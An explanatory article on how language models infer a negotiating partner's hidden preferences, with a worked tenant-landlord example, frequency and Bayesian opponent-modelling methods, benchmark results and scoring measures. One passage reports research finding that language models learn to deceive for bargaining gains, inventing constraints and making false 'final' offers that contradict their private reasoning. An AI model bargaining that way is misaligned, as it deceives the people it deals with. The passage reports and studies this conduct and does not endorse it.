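# How large language models infer a person's hidden preferences in multi-round negotiation

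## What does a negotiating model have to infer that an instruction would have told it?

In multi-issue negotiation, two parties must settle several matters together, such as the price, delivery date and warranty of a machine, to reach a deal. A large language model can now negotiate for one side. It usually knows what its own side wants, but it isn't told what the other person wants, or how badly. It has to infer this from the offers they make, accept and refuse, and from what they say. The resulting estimate is called a partner model, or an "opponent model" in older work. In *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) date the first opponent models to around 1997, long before large language models.

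### A flat to rent

Much of the research uses a simple protocol called alternating offers. One party proposes a complete deal, and the other either accepts it or proposes a complete deal of its own. They take turns until one accepts or time runs out.

A tenant and a landlord, for example, might have to agree on the monthly rent, the move-in date and the length of the lease. Each of these is an issue with a set of possible options. An issue weight measures how much an issue matters to a party, and each party's weights sum to 1. An option score measures how much a party likes one option within an issue, from 0 to 1. A language model negotiating for the landlord can't see the tenant's true weights, which are 0.5 for the rent, 0.3 for the move-in date and 0.2 for the length of the lease.

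| Issue | Options, with the tenant's scores | Tenant's weight | Landlord's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent | $1,400 (1), $1,500 (0.5), $1,600 (0) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Move-in date | 1 June (1), 15 June (0.5), 1 July (0) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Lease length | 12 months (1), 18 months (0.5), 24 months (0) | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The landlord's scores run the other way, so that $1,600, 1 July and 24 months each score 1. The value of a whole deal *o* to either party is the sum, over the issues, of weight times score:

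U(o) = Σ wᵢ × vᵢ(o)

This is an additive utility function, which *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* (2020) describes as a very common choice. The last number needed is the reservation value, the lowest utility at which a party still prefers a deal to walking away. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020) describes it as the least favourable proposal that is still better than no agreement. Suppose the tenant's reservation value is 0.4.

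The weights are worth knowing because they show which trades would benefit both sides. If the two sides split every difference ($1,500, 15 June, 18 months), each gets 0.5. If the tenant accepts the landlord's lease length and gets everything else ($1,400, 1 June, 24 months), the tenant gets 0.8 and the landlord 0.6. They can both gain because they value the issues differently, which is the condition that *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) gives for such trade-offs.

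Real tenants don't think of their preferences as decimal weights. *Learnable Strategies for Bilateral Agent Negotiation over Multiple Issues* acknowledges in a footnote that humans do not necessarily use an explicit utility function. Most experiments therefore assign the partner a set of weights to act on, so that there is a right answer to compare the model's estimate with.

### An instruction can be checked, a choice has to be interpreted

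Suppose the tenant had hired the model instead and given it this instruction: at most $1,500, from 1 June, for 12 months. The instruction states the goal, so anyone can check whether the model did what the tenant asked.

Even an explicit instruction leaves some preferences unstated. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) distinguishes a correct action, which meets the explicit request, from a preferred one, which also fits what the user left unsaid. If someone asks for a drink to go with a sandwich, water, coffee and iced tea are all correct, but a person who always wants cold drinks will be unhappy with the coffee. In a negotiation, the other side gives the model no such request, so the model has to infer everything it needs to know about them.

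Without an instruction, the model has to infer the person's priorities from their choices, which are easy to misread. Say the landlord's model lets the tenant pick between two 12-month leases, one at $1,400 from 1 July and the other at $1,500 from 1 June, and the tenant takes the second. Rent is still the heaviest issue for this tenant, but the second offer is worth 0.75 to them and the first 0.70, because they value moving in a month earlier more than $100 off the rent (0.3 against 0.25). The choice shows only that they prefer the earlier date to the $100 saving, which fits many different sets of weights.

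The error does no harm until a new offer comes up, but an inference from past choices is useful only if it also holds for new offers. If the model has to guess whether the tenant would prefer $1,600 from 1 June or $1,400 from 1 July, "date first" would lead it to pick the June deal, worth 0.5 to the tenant, over the July deal, worth 0.7.

An early and clear statement of this difference, now part of the field's history, came from Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. A customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" has given an instruction, and a system that books the flight has followed it. The same sentence is also evidence. If the flight happened to be expensive, the booking alone would suggest a customer who likes expensive JetBlue flights. The wording suggests that the airline was the point, and leaves it open whether the customer would rather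 pay less, all else equal. So their method treats every utterance as possibly doing two jobs:

P(utterance | preferences, options) = α × P_action + (1 − α) × P_reward

P_action is the probability that a person with these preferences would say this to get the best of the flights on offer. P_reward is the probability that they would say it to describe what they like in general. The number α sets the balance between the two, and Lin and colleagues fixed it at 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each possible set of preferences given the evidence so far. The posterior from one round becomes the starting point for the next.

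Lin and colleagues collected their test data from pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They assigned one player, the speaker, eight hidden numbers for how much to like or dislike features such as carrier and price. Over several rounds, the speaker had to get the other player to book the right flight out of three. To score the estimates, the researchers generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and counted how often the estimated and true preferences led to the same choice. Guessing would match 33% of the time. Estimates based only on the flight the speaker meant matched 52.8% of the time, those based only on the description matched 57.8%, and those based on both matched 59.1%.

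The part of the system that only had to work out which flight the speaker wanted was right 74% of the time. The drop from 74% to 59% gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to learn what someone values than to do what they ask, although the two figures measure different things. The gap appeared even though the test games came from the pairs who had communicated best. The system was built on BERT, a small, older language model, so these percentages are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

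### What assistants miss when users leave things out

Later work on ordinary assistance tests whether the model finds out what the user has not said. In all the tests that follow, the user is a program or another language model with assigned preferences.

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on travel planning, with GPT-4o playing the traveller. The traveller gives the basic trip details but withholds other preferences, and only hints at them even when asked. For example, a traveller who wants direct flights mentions a tightly packed schedule. In the main setting, Claude-4-Sonnet elicited the largest share of preferences by asking, at 26.3%, compared with about 24% for GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Allowing more turns did not reliably help.

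The same models scored much higher when they could submit several options for each booking instead of one. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71 out of 1, but the share of preferences revealed in its conversations fell from 27% to 15%. It was covering more of the possibilities while knowing less about the traveller, so a satisfactory outcome doesn't prove that a model has understood the person.

Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones carry out tasks far better but still ask too little. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 130 phone tasks with missing details, some of which could be inferred from the user's past activity and others learned only by asking. Claude Opus 5, the best of them, completed 91.6% of the required actions but got everything right for the particular user in only 47.7% of the tasks. It got 76.3% of the choices right when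 it could infer the answer, and 51.3% when it had to ask. It asked for about 44% of the details it could learn only by asking, and Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Kimi K3 and two Qwen 3.8 models asked for less. Forcing Claude Sonnet 5 to ask a round of questions before starting work raised the share of these details it asked for from 25.7% to 85.0%, but the share of its questions that were needed fell from 60.4% to 42.5%.

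The difficulty of inferring hidden preferences depends a lot on the subject. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) distinguish "preference unveiling" from "preference following". They tested the former on GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3.5-Haiku, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GPT-4o playing a user who answers truthfully and volunteers nothing. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98%. With three hidden preferences, all four models reached around 90% on medical questions but only 20% to 50% on shopping, though these figures are coarse because there were only ten users per topic. Perhaps the right questions to ask a patient are easier to guess. When the researchers let the user comment on drafts in a summarising task, GPT-4o-mini rose from 64% to 100% on patent documents. A user who reviews drafts also catches slips, so this gain doesn't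 prove that finding the preference is the whole difficulty. In the question-answering task, the most frequent errors were preferences that a model had found and then dropped or only half applied.

Some preferences may not exist when the conversation starts. A shopper may want a feature only after learning that it exists. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of shopping and travel tasks, includes such cases, along with wishes that turn out to be impossible. The strongest of the five models it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference less than 30% of the time. Models also struggle to infer preferences from past conversations. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, a record of a user's earlier feedback and asked what that user would want in a new situation. No model recovered more than 65% of the relevant preference,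 and at most half of what any model proposed was right.

*τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026), the newest study and the closest to negotiation, kept a reader's request for a book fixed and changed only how the model could learn the requirements. Across GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B, success averaged 97.5% when the reader stated every requirement and 75.6% when the model had to ask for some. It fell to 28.3% when the reader never stated at least one requirement, and the model could find it only by proposing books and seeing which ones the reader turned down.

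A short scripted program solved 95.6% of these tasks by listing the possible hidden requirements and striking out every one that a rejected book had satisfied, so the rejections usually contained enough information. Most of the language models' failures came from settling on a book they had never shown to the reader. On a subset of the tasks, telling the models to propose first brought success to between 48% and 62%, and explaining what a refusal means brought it to between 71% and 83%. The scripted program solved all of that subset. So the models failed partly because they didn't know the rules of the game and partly because they used rejections poorly. These requirements were all-or-nothing, with no weights to estimate, which should make the task easier than inferring a tenant's preferences.

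### A partner has reasons to be unreadable

All of those users shared the model's goal. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes the formal version of this situation, called an assistance game. Only the human knows the preferences, and the machine infers them from what the human does. Both receive the same reward, so the human benefits when the machine infers those preferences correctly.

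The tenant might not want to reveal their preferences. A landlord who knew the tenant's weights and the reservation value of 0.4 could hold out for $1,500, 15 June and 24 months, the best deal for the landlord that the tenant would still accept. It gives the landlord 0.8 and the tenant 0.4, half of what the tenant got in the friendlier trade above. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that real models do not reliably exploit such knowledge. The tenant could also gain by lying. They could insist that a short lease is essential, then ask for a lot in return for giving it up, even though it was worth only 0.2 to them.

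Baarslag and colleagues note that sharing information can make both sides better off, but negotiators withhold it for fear of exploitation. They contrast negotiators with users of decision-support software, who do not try to misrepresent what they want. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) cites a 1983 result by Myerson and Satterthwaite that when both sides have private information, no set of rules can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade while also making both sides willing to take part and giving them an incentive to be honest.

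The same paper found that language models learn to deceive when training rewards them for bargaining gains. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared buyers' messages with their private reasoning in simulated supply-chain talks between language models. It found invented constraints and "final" offers that the buyer did not intend as final. The labels came from another language model, and the paper treats them as exploratory. Both results concern models bargaining with models, so they show that models respond to the incentive to deceive but don't show how often people do the same.

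Refusals also become harder to interpret. In the book test, a rejection always meant that the book failed some requirement, but a tenant with a reservation value of 0.4 may turn down an offer worth 0.65 just because they hope for a better one. There are also few refusals to learn from. According to Baarslag and colleagues, two people may exchange as few as ten offers in a session, while two programs can exchange thousands in under a minute.

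Offers are in one way better evidence than talk, because the other side can accept them. A tenant who proposes $1,600 to seem relaxed about the rent may end up paying it.

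## How can offers and choices reveal a person's weights?

When a person picks deal *a* over deal *b*, deal *a* must be worth at least as much to them:

U(a) ≥ U(b)

This rules out every set of weights under which *b* would have been the better deal. The main methods for estimating weights are older than large language models, and they add assumptions to this inequality to infer more about the weights from each offer. A language model given only the same offers has no extra information, so it needs similar assumptions, even if it never writes them down.

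### What a choice rules out

Take the tenant who chose $1,500 from 1 June over $1,400 from 1 July, both for 12 months. They gave up half of the rent score to get the whole of the move-in score. The lease length was the same in both deals, so it cancels out, which leaves:

w_date ≥ 0.5 × w_rent

The tenant can't care more than twice as much about the rent as about the move-in date, but any weights within that limit are still possible. Suppose the landlord's model were given the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but not which issue each belonged to. There would be six possible assignments, and this choice would eliminate only one of them (rent 0.5, date 0.2, lease 0.3).

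Well-chosen further choices narrow the candidates quickly. If the tenant also prefers $1,400 from 1 July to $1,600 from 1 June, the rent must weigh at least as much as the date, and two candidates remain. If they then prefer $1,400 for 24 months to $1,600 for 12 months, with the same move-in date, only the true weights are left.

Negotiators don't have to answer such convenient questions, but their refusals can reveal some of the same information. Baarslag and colleagues note that negotiating programs commonly accept an offer if it is worth more to them than the one they were about to make. If the tenant follows that rule, a refusal followed by a counteroffer means that they value the counteroffer at least as much as the deal they refused. Baarslag and colleagues also describe a method for learning from refusals directly. If a partner proposes a deal and then refuses a version that differs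 in one issue, the refusal is taken as evidence that the original option on that issue matters to them. This method requires few assumptions, but it probably finds only some of the partner's preferences.

Real people are also inconsistent, especially when two deals are nearly as good as each other. One slip would eliminate the true weights for good. The usual remedy is to make better deals more likely choices instead of certain ones, with the probability of choosing a deal proportional to exp(β × U). For two deals:

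P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / [exp(β × U(a)) + exp(β × U(b))]

If β is 0, the person chooses at random. The larger β is, the closer the rule comes to the strict inequality. With β at an illustrative value of 10, the tenant chooses the 1 June deal over the 1 July deal (0.75 against 0.70) 62% of the time, and chooses $1,400 from 1 July over $1,600 from 1 June (0.70 against 0.50) 88% of the time.

Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a posterior. If all six candidates start equally likely, at 17% each, the first choice now leaves the eliminated candidate with 8%. The two candidates that put the move-in date first rise from 33% to 44% combined, because a tenant who cared most about the date would have made that choice more reliably. The true weights fall from 17% to 14%, so one honest choice can move a sound method's estimate slightly away from the truth.

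### Counting what stays the same

In an ordinary negotiation, most of the evidence about a tenant's weights comes from the tenant's own offers. Each offer picks one of the 27 possible deals for the flat, but the tenant isn't just picking the deal they like best, or they would repeat it every round. A method therefore needs a theory of how people make concessions to infer the weights from the sequence of offers.

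Say the tenant makes these four offers:

| Offer | Rent | Move-in date | Lease length | Option scores | Worth to the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,400 | 1 June | 12 months | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | $1,400 | 1 June | 18 months | 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 3 | $1,400 | 15 June | 18 months | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 4 | $1,400 | 15 June | 24 months | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.65 |

The landlord's model is given the deals but not the last two columns. The simplest theory is that people hold on to what matters most and give way first on what matters least. The frequency method turns this theory into a count. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, trace the method to a program by van Krimpen and colleagues. They say the method assumes that people propose only deals they would accept and tend to concede as the deadline approaches.

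The method compares each offer with the one before it. Each issue that has not changed gains 1 − *t* points, where *t* is the share of the negotiation time that has passed. Keeping an issue unchanged therefore counts for more early on than it does late, when the deadline may force anyone to concede. Dividing each issue's points by the total gives the estimated weights.

If the tenant's second, third and fourth offers come at *t* = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the points add up like this:

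| Change | Points for each unchanged issue | Rent | Move-in date | Lease length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 to 2 | 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.75 | changed |
| Offer 2 to 3 | 0.50 | +0.50 | changed | +0.50 |
| Offer 3 to 4 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | changed |
| Total | | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Estimated weight | | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The true weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the order is right and the numbers are very close. The numbers are close by luck, because the method uses only which issues changed and when. A tenant with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 could have made the same offers.

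To score the options, the method separately counts how often each one appears and divides by the count of the most frequent option on that issue. With so few offers, the estimates are poor. The tenant proposed 18 months twice and the other two lengths once each, so the method estimates that they like 18 months best (1) and like 12 and 24 months equally (0.5 each). In fact they want 12 months and give 24 months a score of 0.

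The weights have problems too. Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix (2017), in *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation*, set out three ways in which negotiating programs break the method's assumptions:

- They may concede overall while their offers jump up and down in value, so comparing one offer with the next misleads.
- They may repeat the same offer for a long time to avoid giving anything away. Every issue then gains points equally, and the estimated weights drift towards 1/n for each of the n issues.
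- Later on, they may give way on an important issue and make up for it on several small ones.

Repeated offers can badly distort the estimate even with the time discount. Suppose the tenant repeats the first offer five times, up to half-time, and only then makes the same three concessions, at *t* = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The estimate becomes 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The ranking stays the same, but the tenant would appear nearly indifferent about which issue it trades in the landlord's model.

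Tunalı and colleagues address this by comparing blocks of offers, or windows, instead of single offers. For each issue, they use a chi-squared test to check whether the mix of options has changed from one window to the next. An unchanged issue gains points only if the partner has conceded on at least one other issue, so pure repetition no longer counts. In their experiments the gain was 10 × (1 − *t*⁵), where *t* is the fraction of time elapsed, so 97% of the gain remains at half-time. Kuru and colleagues print the discount with the power outside the bracket. With the same exponent, that would be (1 − *t*)⁵, which leaves only 3% at half-time, so anyone comparing the two papers should check which version they are using. In simulated negotiations between programs, the windowed method ranked the issues more accurately than the original method in all eight scenarios. It needs at least two full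 windows before it can estimate the weights, so it suits programs that exchange hundreds of offers better than a tenant who makes four.

Simple counting is still in use. *ChargingBoul* (2025), for example, describes a negotiating program that updates a frequency-based estimate with every offer it receives.

### Weighing up candidate weights

Counting gives a single answer with no measure of confidence, whereas Bayesian methods assign a probability to each possible answer. Baarslag and colleagues describe Zeng and Sycara's method as the oldest and most popular Bayesian way to estimate a reservation value, the worst price a partner would accept. It takes starting probabilities for the possible values from earlier negotiations and updates them with each new offer, assuming that early offers are probably far from the limit. The method covers a single issue, so there are no weights to estimate.

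Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008), in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, extended the idea to several issues. Each candidate in their method is a complete description of the partner's preferences, made up of an order of importance for the issues and a shape for the scores on each issue. The scores can rise or fall in a straight line, or peak partway along the range. A fixed rule turns the order into weights, which for three issues are 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

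The difficulty is that a candidate says how much each offer would be worth to the partner, but nobody can see how much the partner meant to ask for. Hindriks and Tykhonov fill the gap with an assumed concession schedule. Their partner starts by asking for a utility of 1 and comes down by 0.05 each round. They then use a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to score each candidate by how closely it fits the schedule:

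P(offer | candidate) ∝ exp(−(U − target)² / 2σ²)

U is what the offer would be worth to the partner if the candidate were true, and the target is the value the schedule predicts. The number σ allows for partners who don't follow the schedule exactly. The posterior is each candidate's probability multiplied by this score, then divided by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1.

We can try the method on the tenant's four offers. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the option scores are known and that the candidate weights are the six ways of assigning 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the issues. The targets are 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and σ is 0.1.

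On the true weights, the fourth offer is worth 0.65, which misses the target of 0.7 by 0.05 and scores 0.88. If the weights for move-in date and lease length were the other way round, the offer would be worth 0.60, which misses by 0.10 and scores 0.61. Doing this for every candidate and every offer gives these probabilities:

| Rent, date, lease | After offer 1 | After offer 2 | After offer 3 | After offer 4 |
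|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 (true) | 17% | 23% | 39% | 57% |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 17% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 17% | 23% | 14% | 8% |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 17% | 20% | 5% | under 1% |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 17% | 7% | 5% | under 1% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 17% | 7% | 2% | under 1% |

The first offer reveals nothing about the weights, because it has the tenant's favourite option on every issue and is therefore worth 1 whatever the weights are. Hindriks and Tykhonov make the same point about their own method, which uses the first offer to learn only about option scores. After four offers, the model's probability that rent has the largest weight can reach 92%, but it is much less certain which issue comes second.

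Averaging the candidates by their probabilities gives weights of 0.48, 0.28 and 0.24. The model can use these weights to estimate what a new deal would be worth to the tenant. For the trade that gives the tenant everything except the short lease, the estimate is 0.76, close to the true value of 0.8.

All these percentages depend on σ, which is a guess. The same four offers give the true weights a probability of 88% if σ is 0.05, but only 32% if σ is 0.2. Hindriks and Tykhonov warn that too much certainty about the partner's tactics can lead to wrong results.

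The number of candidates also grows very fast with the number of issues. If the scores on each issue can take three possible shapes, there are 162 candidates for three issues and about 214 billion for ten. Hindriks and Tykhonov therefore offer a faster version that updates each weight and each shape separately, using the current best guess for all the others. They tested both versions on negotiations between programs and judged them by the deals the programs reached. They left a comparison with the partner's true preferences for later work.

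Tunalı and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which the simpler frequency methods tended to do better in practice than Bayesian ones, partly because they assume less about how the partner behaves and partly because they run faster. Some systems built on language models still use the Bayesian formula. In *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) use the same bell curve to score offers in simulated six-party talks between agents running on GPT-4.1, and add a second score for what the parties say.

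### When the tenant concedes differently

The schedule does most of the work in these estimates, and the tenant may not follow it. Imagine that the tenant pretends the short lease is essential, holding firm on it and giving way on the other two issues:

| Offer | Rent | Move-in date | Lease length | True worth to the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,400 | 1 June | 12 months | 1.00 |
| 2 | $1,500 | 1 June | 12 months | 0.75 |
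| 3 | $1,500 | 15 June | 12 months | 0.60 |

If the second and third offers come at *t* = 0.25 and 0.5, the frequency method gives rent 0.2, date 0.3 and lease 0.5, which are the true weights in reverse order. The Bayesian method, with the same targets and σ as before, gives a combined probability of 74% to the two candidates in which the lease has the largest weight, and the probability of the true weights falls to 2%.

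The Bayesian error comes entirely from the schedule. It assumed targets of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 for these offers, but the tenant was coming down to 0.75 and 0.60. Given the tenant's real figures, the model would have ranked the true weights as the most likely candidate, at 32%. Because the schedule assumed small concessions, the model treated a large concession on rent as a small one and gave rent a low weight.

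The bluff is risky because the landlord could accept the third offer, which is worth only 0.60 to the tenant. A tenant who is in a hurry, or who thinks the landlord cares mainly about rent, might make the same offers and cause the same error without bluffing.

A tenant who never changes their offer is less of a problem for the Bayesian method than one who makes misleading concessions. Repeating the first offer is equally likely under all six candidates, so the probabilities don't change. Hindriks and Tykhonov point out that a program can notice this and change its behaviour, for instance by waiting for a better offer. Misleading concessions give no such warning, because they shift the probabilities just as honest ones would.

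### What offers can't settle

Even sincere offers don't fully reveal a person's weights, because a person may hold firm either because an issue is important to them or as a tactic. Baarslag and colleagues give a standard formula for how much a negotiator demands over time, in which a single number sets how quickly they concede. Halfway through the allotted time, a tenant with a reservation value of 0.4 would still demand 0.98 if they concede slowly (a "Boulware" tactic), 0.70 if they concede steadily, and 0.48 if they concede quickly (a "Conceder" tactic), even though their weights could be exactly the same in all three cases.

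The offers also don't show whether a value comes from an issue's weight or from the scores of its options. As before, the four sincere offers came from a tenant with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, who gives 15 June a score of 0.5. A second tenant has weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 and gives 15 June a score of 0.75, because mid-June would be fine but July would be a disaster. Both tenants value the four offers at exactly 1.00, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.65. No method could use these offers to tell the tenants apart, even if it knew each offer's exact value, yet rent is the heaviest issue only for the first tenant.

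The landlord offers a lease at $1,400 from 1 July for 24 months. This is worth 0.5 to the first tenant and 0.2 to the second, who would rather walk away. If the tenant accepts, the landlord's model can identify them as the first. A refusal leaves both possible, because the first tenant might also refuse in the hope of a better offer. Hindriks and Tykhonov narrow the possibilities in advance by building the scores from straight lines and peaks, which helps if people's preferences have those shapes.

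The reservation value is even harder to infer. If the tenant proposes only deals they would accept, their last offer shows that they would settle for 0.65. Their true limit is 0.4, but any limit below 0.65 would fit the offers equally well. The methods that Baarslag and colleagues review look for the point where a partner stops conceding as the deadline approaches, but they cover only single-issue negotiations. Baarslag and colleagues called extending them to several issues an open problem, and Konishi and colleagues still list reservation values among what their method doesn't infer.

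More offers would help with some of this, but people don't make many. Hindriks and Tykhonov put a typical negotiation at 5 to 30 moves. In *Conflict-based negotiation strategy for human-agent negotiation*, Keskin, Buzcu and Aydoğan (2023) observe that existing methods may make good predictions after hundreds of offers, but negotiations between a person and a program usually last no more than tens of rounds.

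The 57% in the worked example was also inflated because the model had only six candidates to choose from. If the weights can be any multiples of 0.1 that sum to 1, with at least 0.1 for each issue, there are 36 candidates. The same four offers then give the true weights a probability of only 10%. The most likely candidate, at 13%, is 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which happens to fit the assumed schedule perfectly. The probability that rent is the heaviest issue is still 83%. If the tenant concedes roughly as the schedule assumes, a few offers can show which issue matters most to them long before there are enough offers to estimate the weights accurately.

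## How is an inference scored against the true preferences?

A model that correctly identifies only the tenant's top priority, rent, can score perfectly on one measure and poorly on another. Its score also depends on where the true preferences come from and how researchers find out what the model has inferred.

### Where the truth comes from

The true preferences are known most exactly when a program assigns them as weights. For *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that divides 100 points among five issues for each side. No two issues are worth the same to a side, so each side has one top priority and one correct ranking. Two language models then negotiate using these points as their preferences.

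*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fixes both the simulated partner's preferences and the rule it acts on. The negotiations are only about price, so there are no issue weights to infer, but the partner has a hidden reservation value. Because the rule is known, *TERMS-Bench* can calculate the exact posterior, which is what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the same evidence. Scoring a model against this posterior is fairer than scoring it against the truth alone. The two tenants in the last section made identical offers with different weights, so a model scored against the truth alone would lose marks for picking the wrong tenant, even though no method could have told them apart.

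Assigned weights are useful only if the partner acts on them. A scripted program does so by design, but a language model may not. In the simulated car sales of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, the final price followed the first price mentioned much more closely than it followed either side's weight on price. If a partner's offers barely depend on its weights, a poor estimate of those weights is weak evidence that a model is bad at inferring preferences. Simulations also can't show that real people would make the same offers.

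Researchers can instead assign point values to human negotiators. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (Cui and Lin, 2026) uses CaSiNo, a collection of 1,030 conversations in which two people divide up food, water and firewood for a camping trip. Each person has a private order of priority, with the items worth 5, 4 and 3 points per package. Because the preferences are assigned, the true order is known exactly, but someone who is told that firewood matters most may not fight for it as they would for something they really wanted. Everyone also has the same three point values, so a model only has to infer their order, and these conversations can't test whether it can tell a strong priority from a slight one.

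The last option is to ask people what they want. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had 500 people rate their own preferences about flights and then choose one flight out of three, five times. These preferences are real, but the choices did not always match the ratings. Either the person misjudged their own priorities or they chose carelessly, and we can't tell which from the data. A self-report is therefore also an estimate, and a model could predict someone's choices well while inferring preferences that differ from the ones they reported.

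### Right order, wrong numbers

The tenant's true weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for the move-in date and 0.2 for the lease length. Compare three estimates:

- The flattened estimate is 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31. The frequency method produced it in the last section, when the tenant kept repeating the first offer.
- The swapped estimate is 0.50, 0.24 and 0.26. It has the rent exactly right but puts the lease ahead of the date.
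- The equal estimate gives every issue a third, which is what a model could say before the negotiation began.

The table shows how the inferences score on the main measures. The model is assumed to have the correct option scores already, so only the weights it infers can be wrong.

| Measure | Flattened | Swapped | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top priority | right | right | none named |
| Exact order | right | wrong | none named |
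| Kendall's tau over the issues | 1 | 0.33 | undefined |
| Spearman's rho over the issues | 1 | 0.50 | undefined |
| Total absolute error in the weights | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Root mean squared error over all 27 deals | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Kendall's tau over all 27 deals | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Correct choices between two deals | 97% | 92% | 89% |

Top-priority accuracy is the share of cases in which the model correctly identifies the issue that matters most to the partner, regardless of how it ranks the rest. Exact-order accuracy counts a case only if the whole ranking is right, so one swap near the bottom scores the same as a complete reversal. The two scores can differ widely for the same model. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that Cui and Lin trained on the camping conversations scored 76% on top priority and 54% on exact order.

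Rank correlations give partial credit. Kendall's tau looks at every pair of issues:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The swapped estimate has two pairs right and one wrong, so its tau is 1/3. Spearman's rho is based on the sum of the squared differences between each issue's true and estimated rank, so one large misplacement counts for more than several small ones. Both measures range from −1 to 1 and ignore the size of the weights.

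That can matter a lot in a negotiation. Suppose the landlord is considering two offers with the same move-in date, one at $1,500 for 24 months and the other at $1,600 for 12 months. The flattened estimate has a perfect tau, but it wrongly implies that the tenant would pay the extra $100 for the shorter lease, because it assigns a value of 0.31 to the shorter lease and only 0.18 to the $100. The tenant's true values are 0.20 and 0.25, so they would rather keep the money.

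The distance between the weight vectors reveals this problem. The simplest way to measure it is to add up the absolute errors. For the flattened estimate, they total 0.14 + 0.03 + 0.11 = 0.28, not much better than the 0.33 for equal weights. The swapped estimate is off by only 0.12, but it would lead the landlord to offer a shorter lease when an earlier move-in date would please the tenant more.

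Even if a model infers the weights perfectly, they don't show which outcome the partner wants on each issue. A tenant who wants a 12-month lease and one who wants 24 months could both give lease length a weight of 0.2. Li and colleagues therefore check separately whether a model identifies the one issue on which both sides want the same outcome.

### Scoring whole deals

Another approach is to score what the estimate implies about every possible deal, which tests the weights and the option scores together. Kuru and colleagues calculate each deal's utility twice, once from the true preferences (U) and once from the estimate (Û), and take the root mean squared error over all N deals:

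RMSE = √[(1/N) × Σ(Û − U)²]

RMSE squares the errors before averaging them, so large errors count for more, and then takes the square root, which puts the result on the same scale as utility. If utilities run from 0 to 1, an RMSE of 0.07 is a typical error of about 7% of the distance between the worst deal and the best. Konishi and colleagues report squared errors in raw points, so doubling everyone's points would make those errors four times as large without making the estimates any worse.

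Kuru and colleagues also rank all the deals by true utility and by estimated utility, then correlate the two rankings. In their simulated negotiations, o4-mini ranked the deals for a car purchase more accurately than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but had a higher RMSE. The right measure depends on the use, because a ranking is enough to choose between two offers, but the landlord needs utility values to judge whether the tenant would rather walk away.

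Even a naive guess at the weights can produce a high correlation over deals. In the flat example, equal weights get a tau of 0.84, the same as the swapped estimate to two decimal places. The 27 deals form 351 pairs, and in 189 of them one deal is at least as good for the tenant on every issue. Any positive weights rank those pairs correctly. Kuru and colleagues' models also had to estimate the option scores, so the 0.84 baseline doesn't apply to their results, but a correlation over deals should always be reported with the score of a naive guess.

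The same problem affects tests that ask a model to predict new choices. If the landlord's model has to say which of two deals the tenant would prefer, equal weights are right 89% of the time when a coin toss settles ties. Keeping only the pairs with a real trade-off makes the test harder without changing the estimates. Equal weights are then right 75% of the time, the swapped estimate 82% and the flattened estimate 93%.

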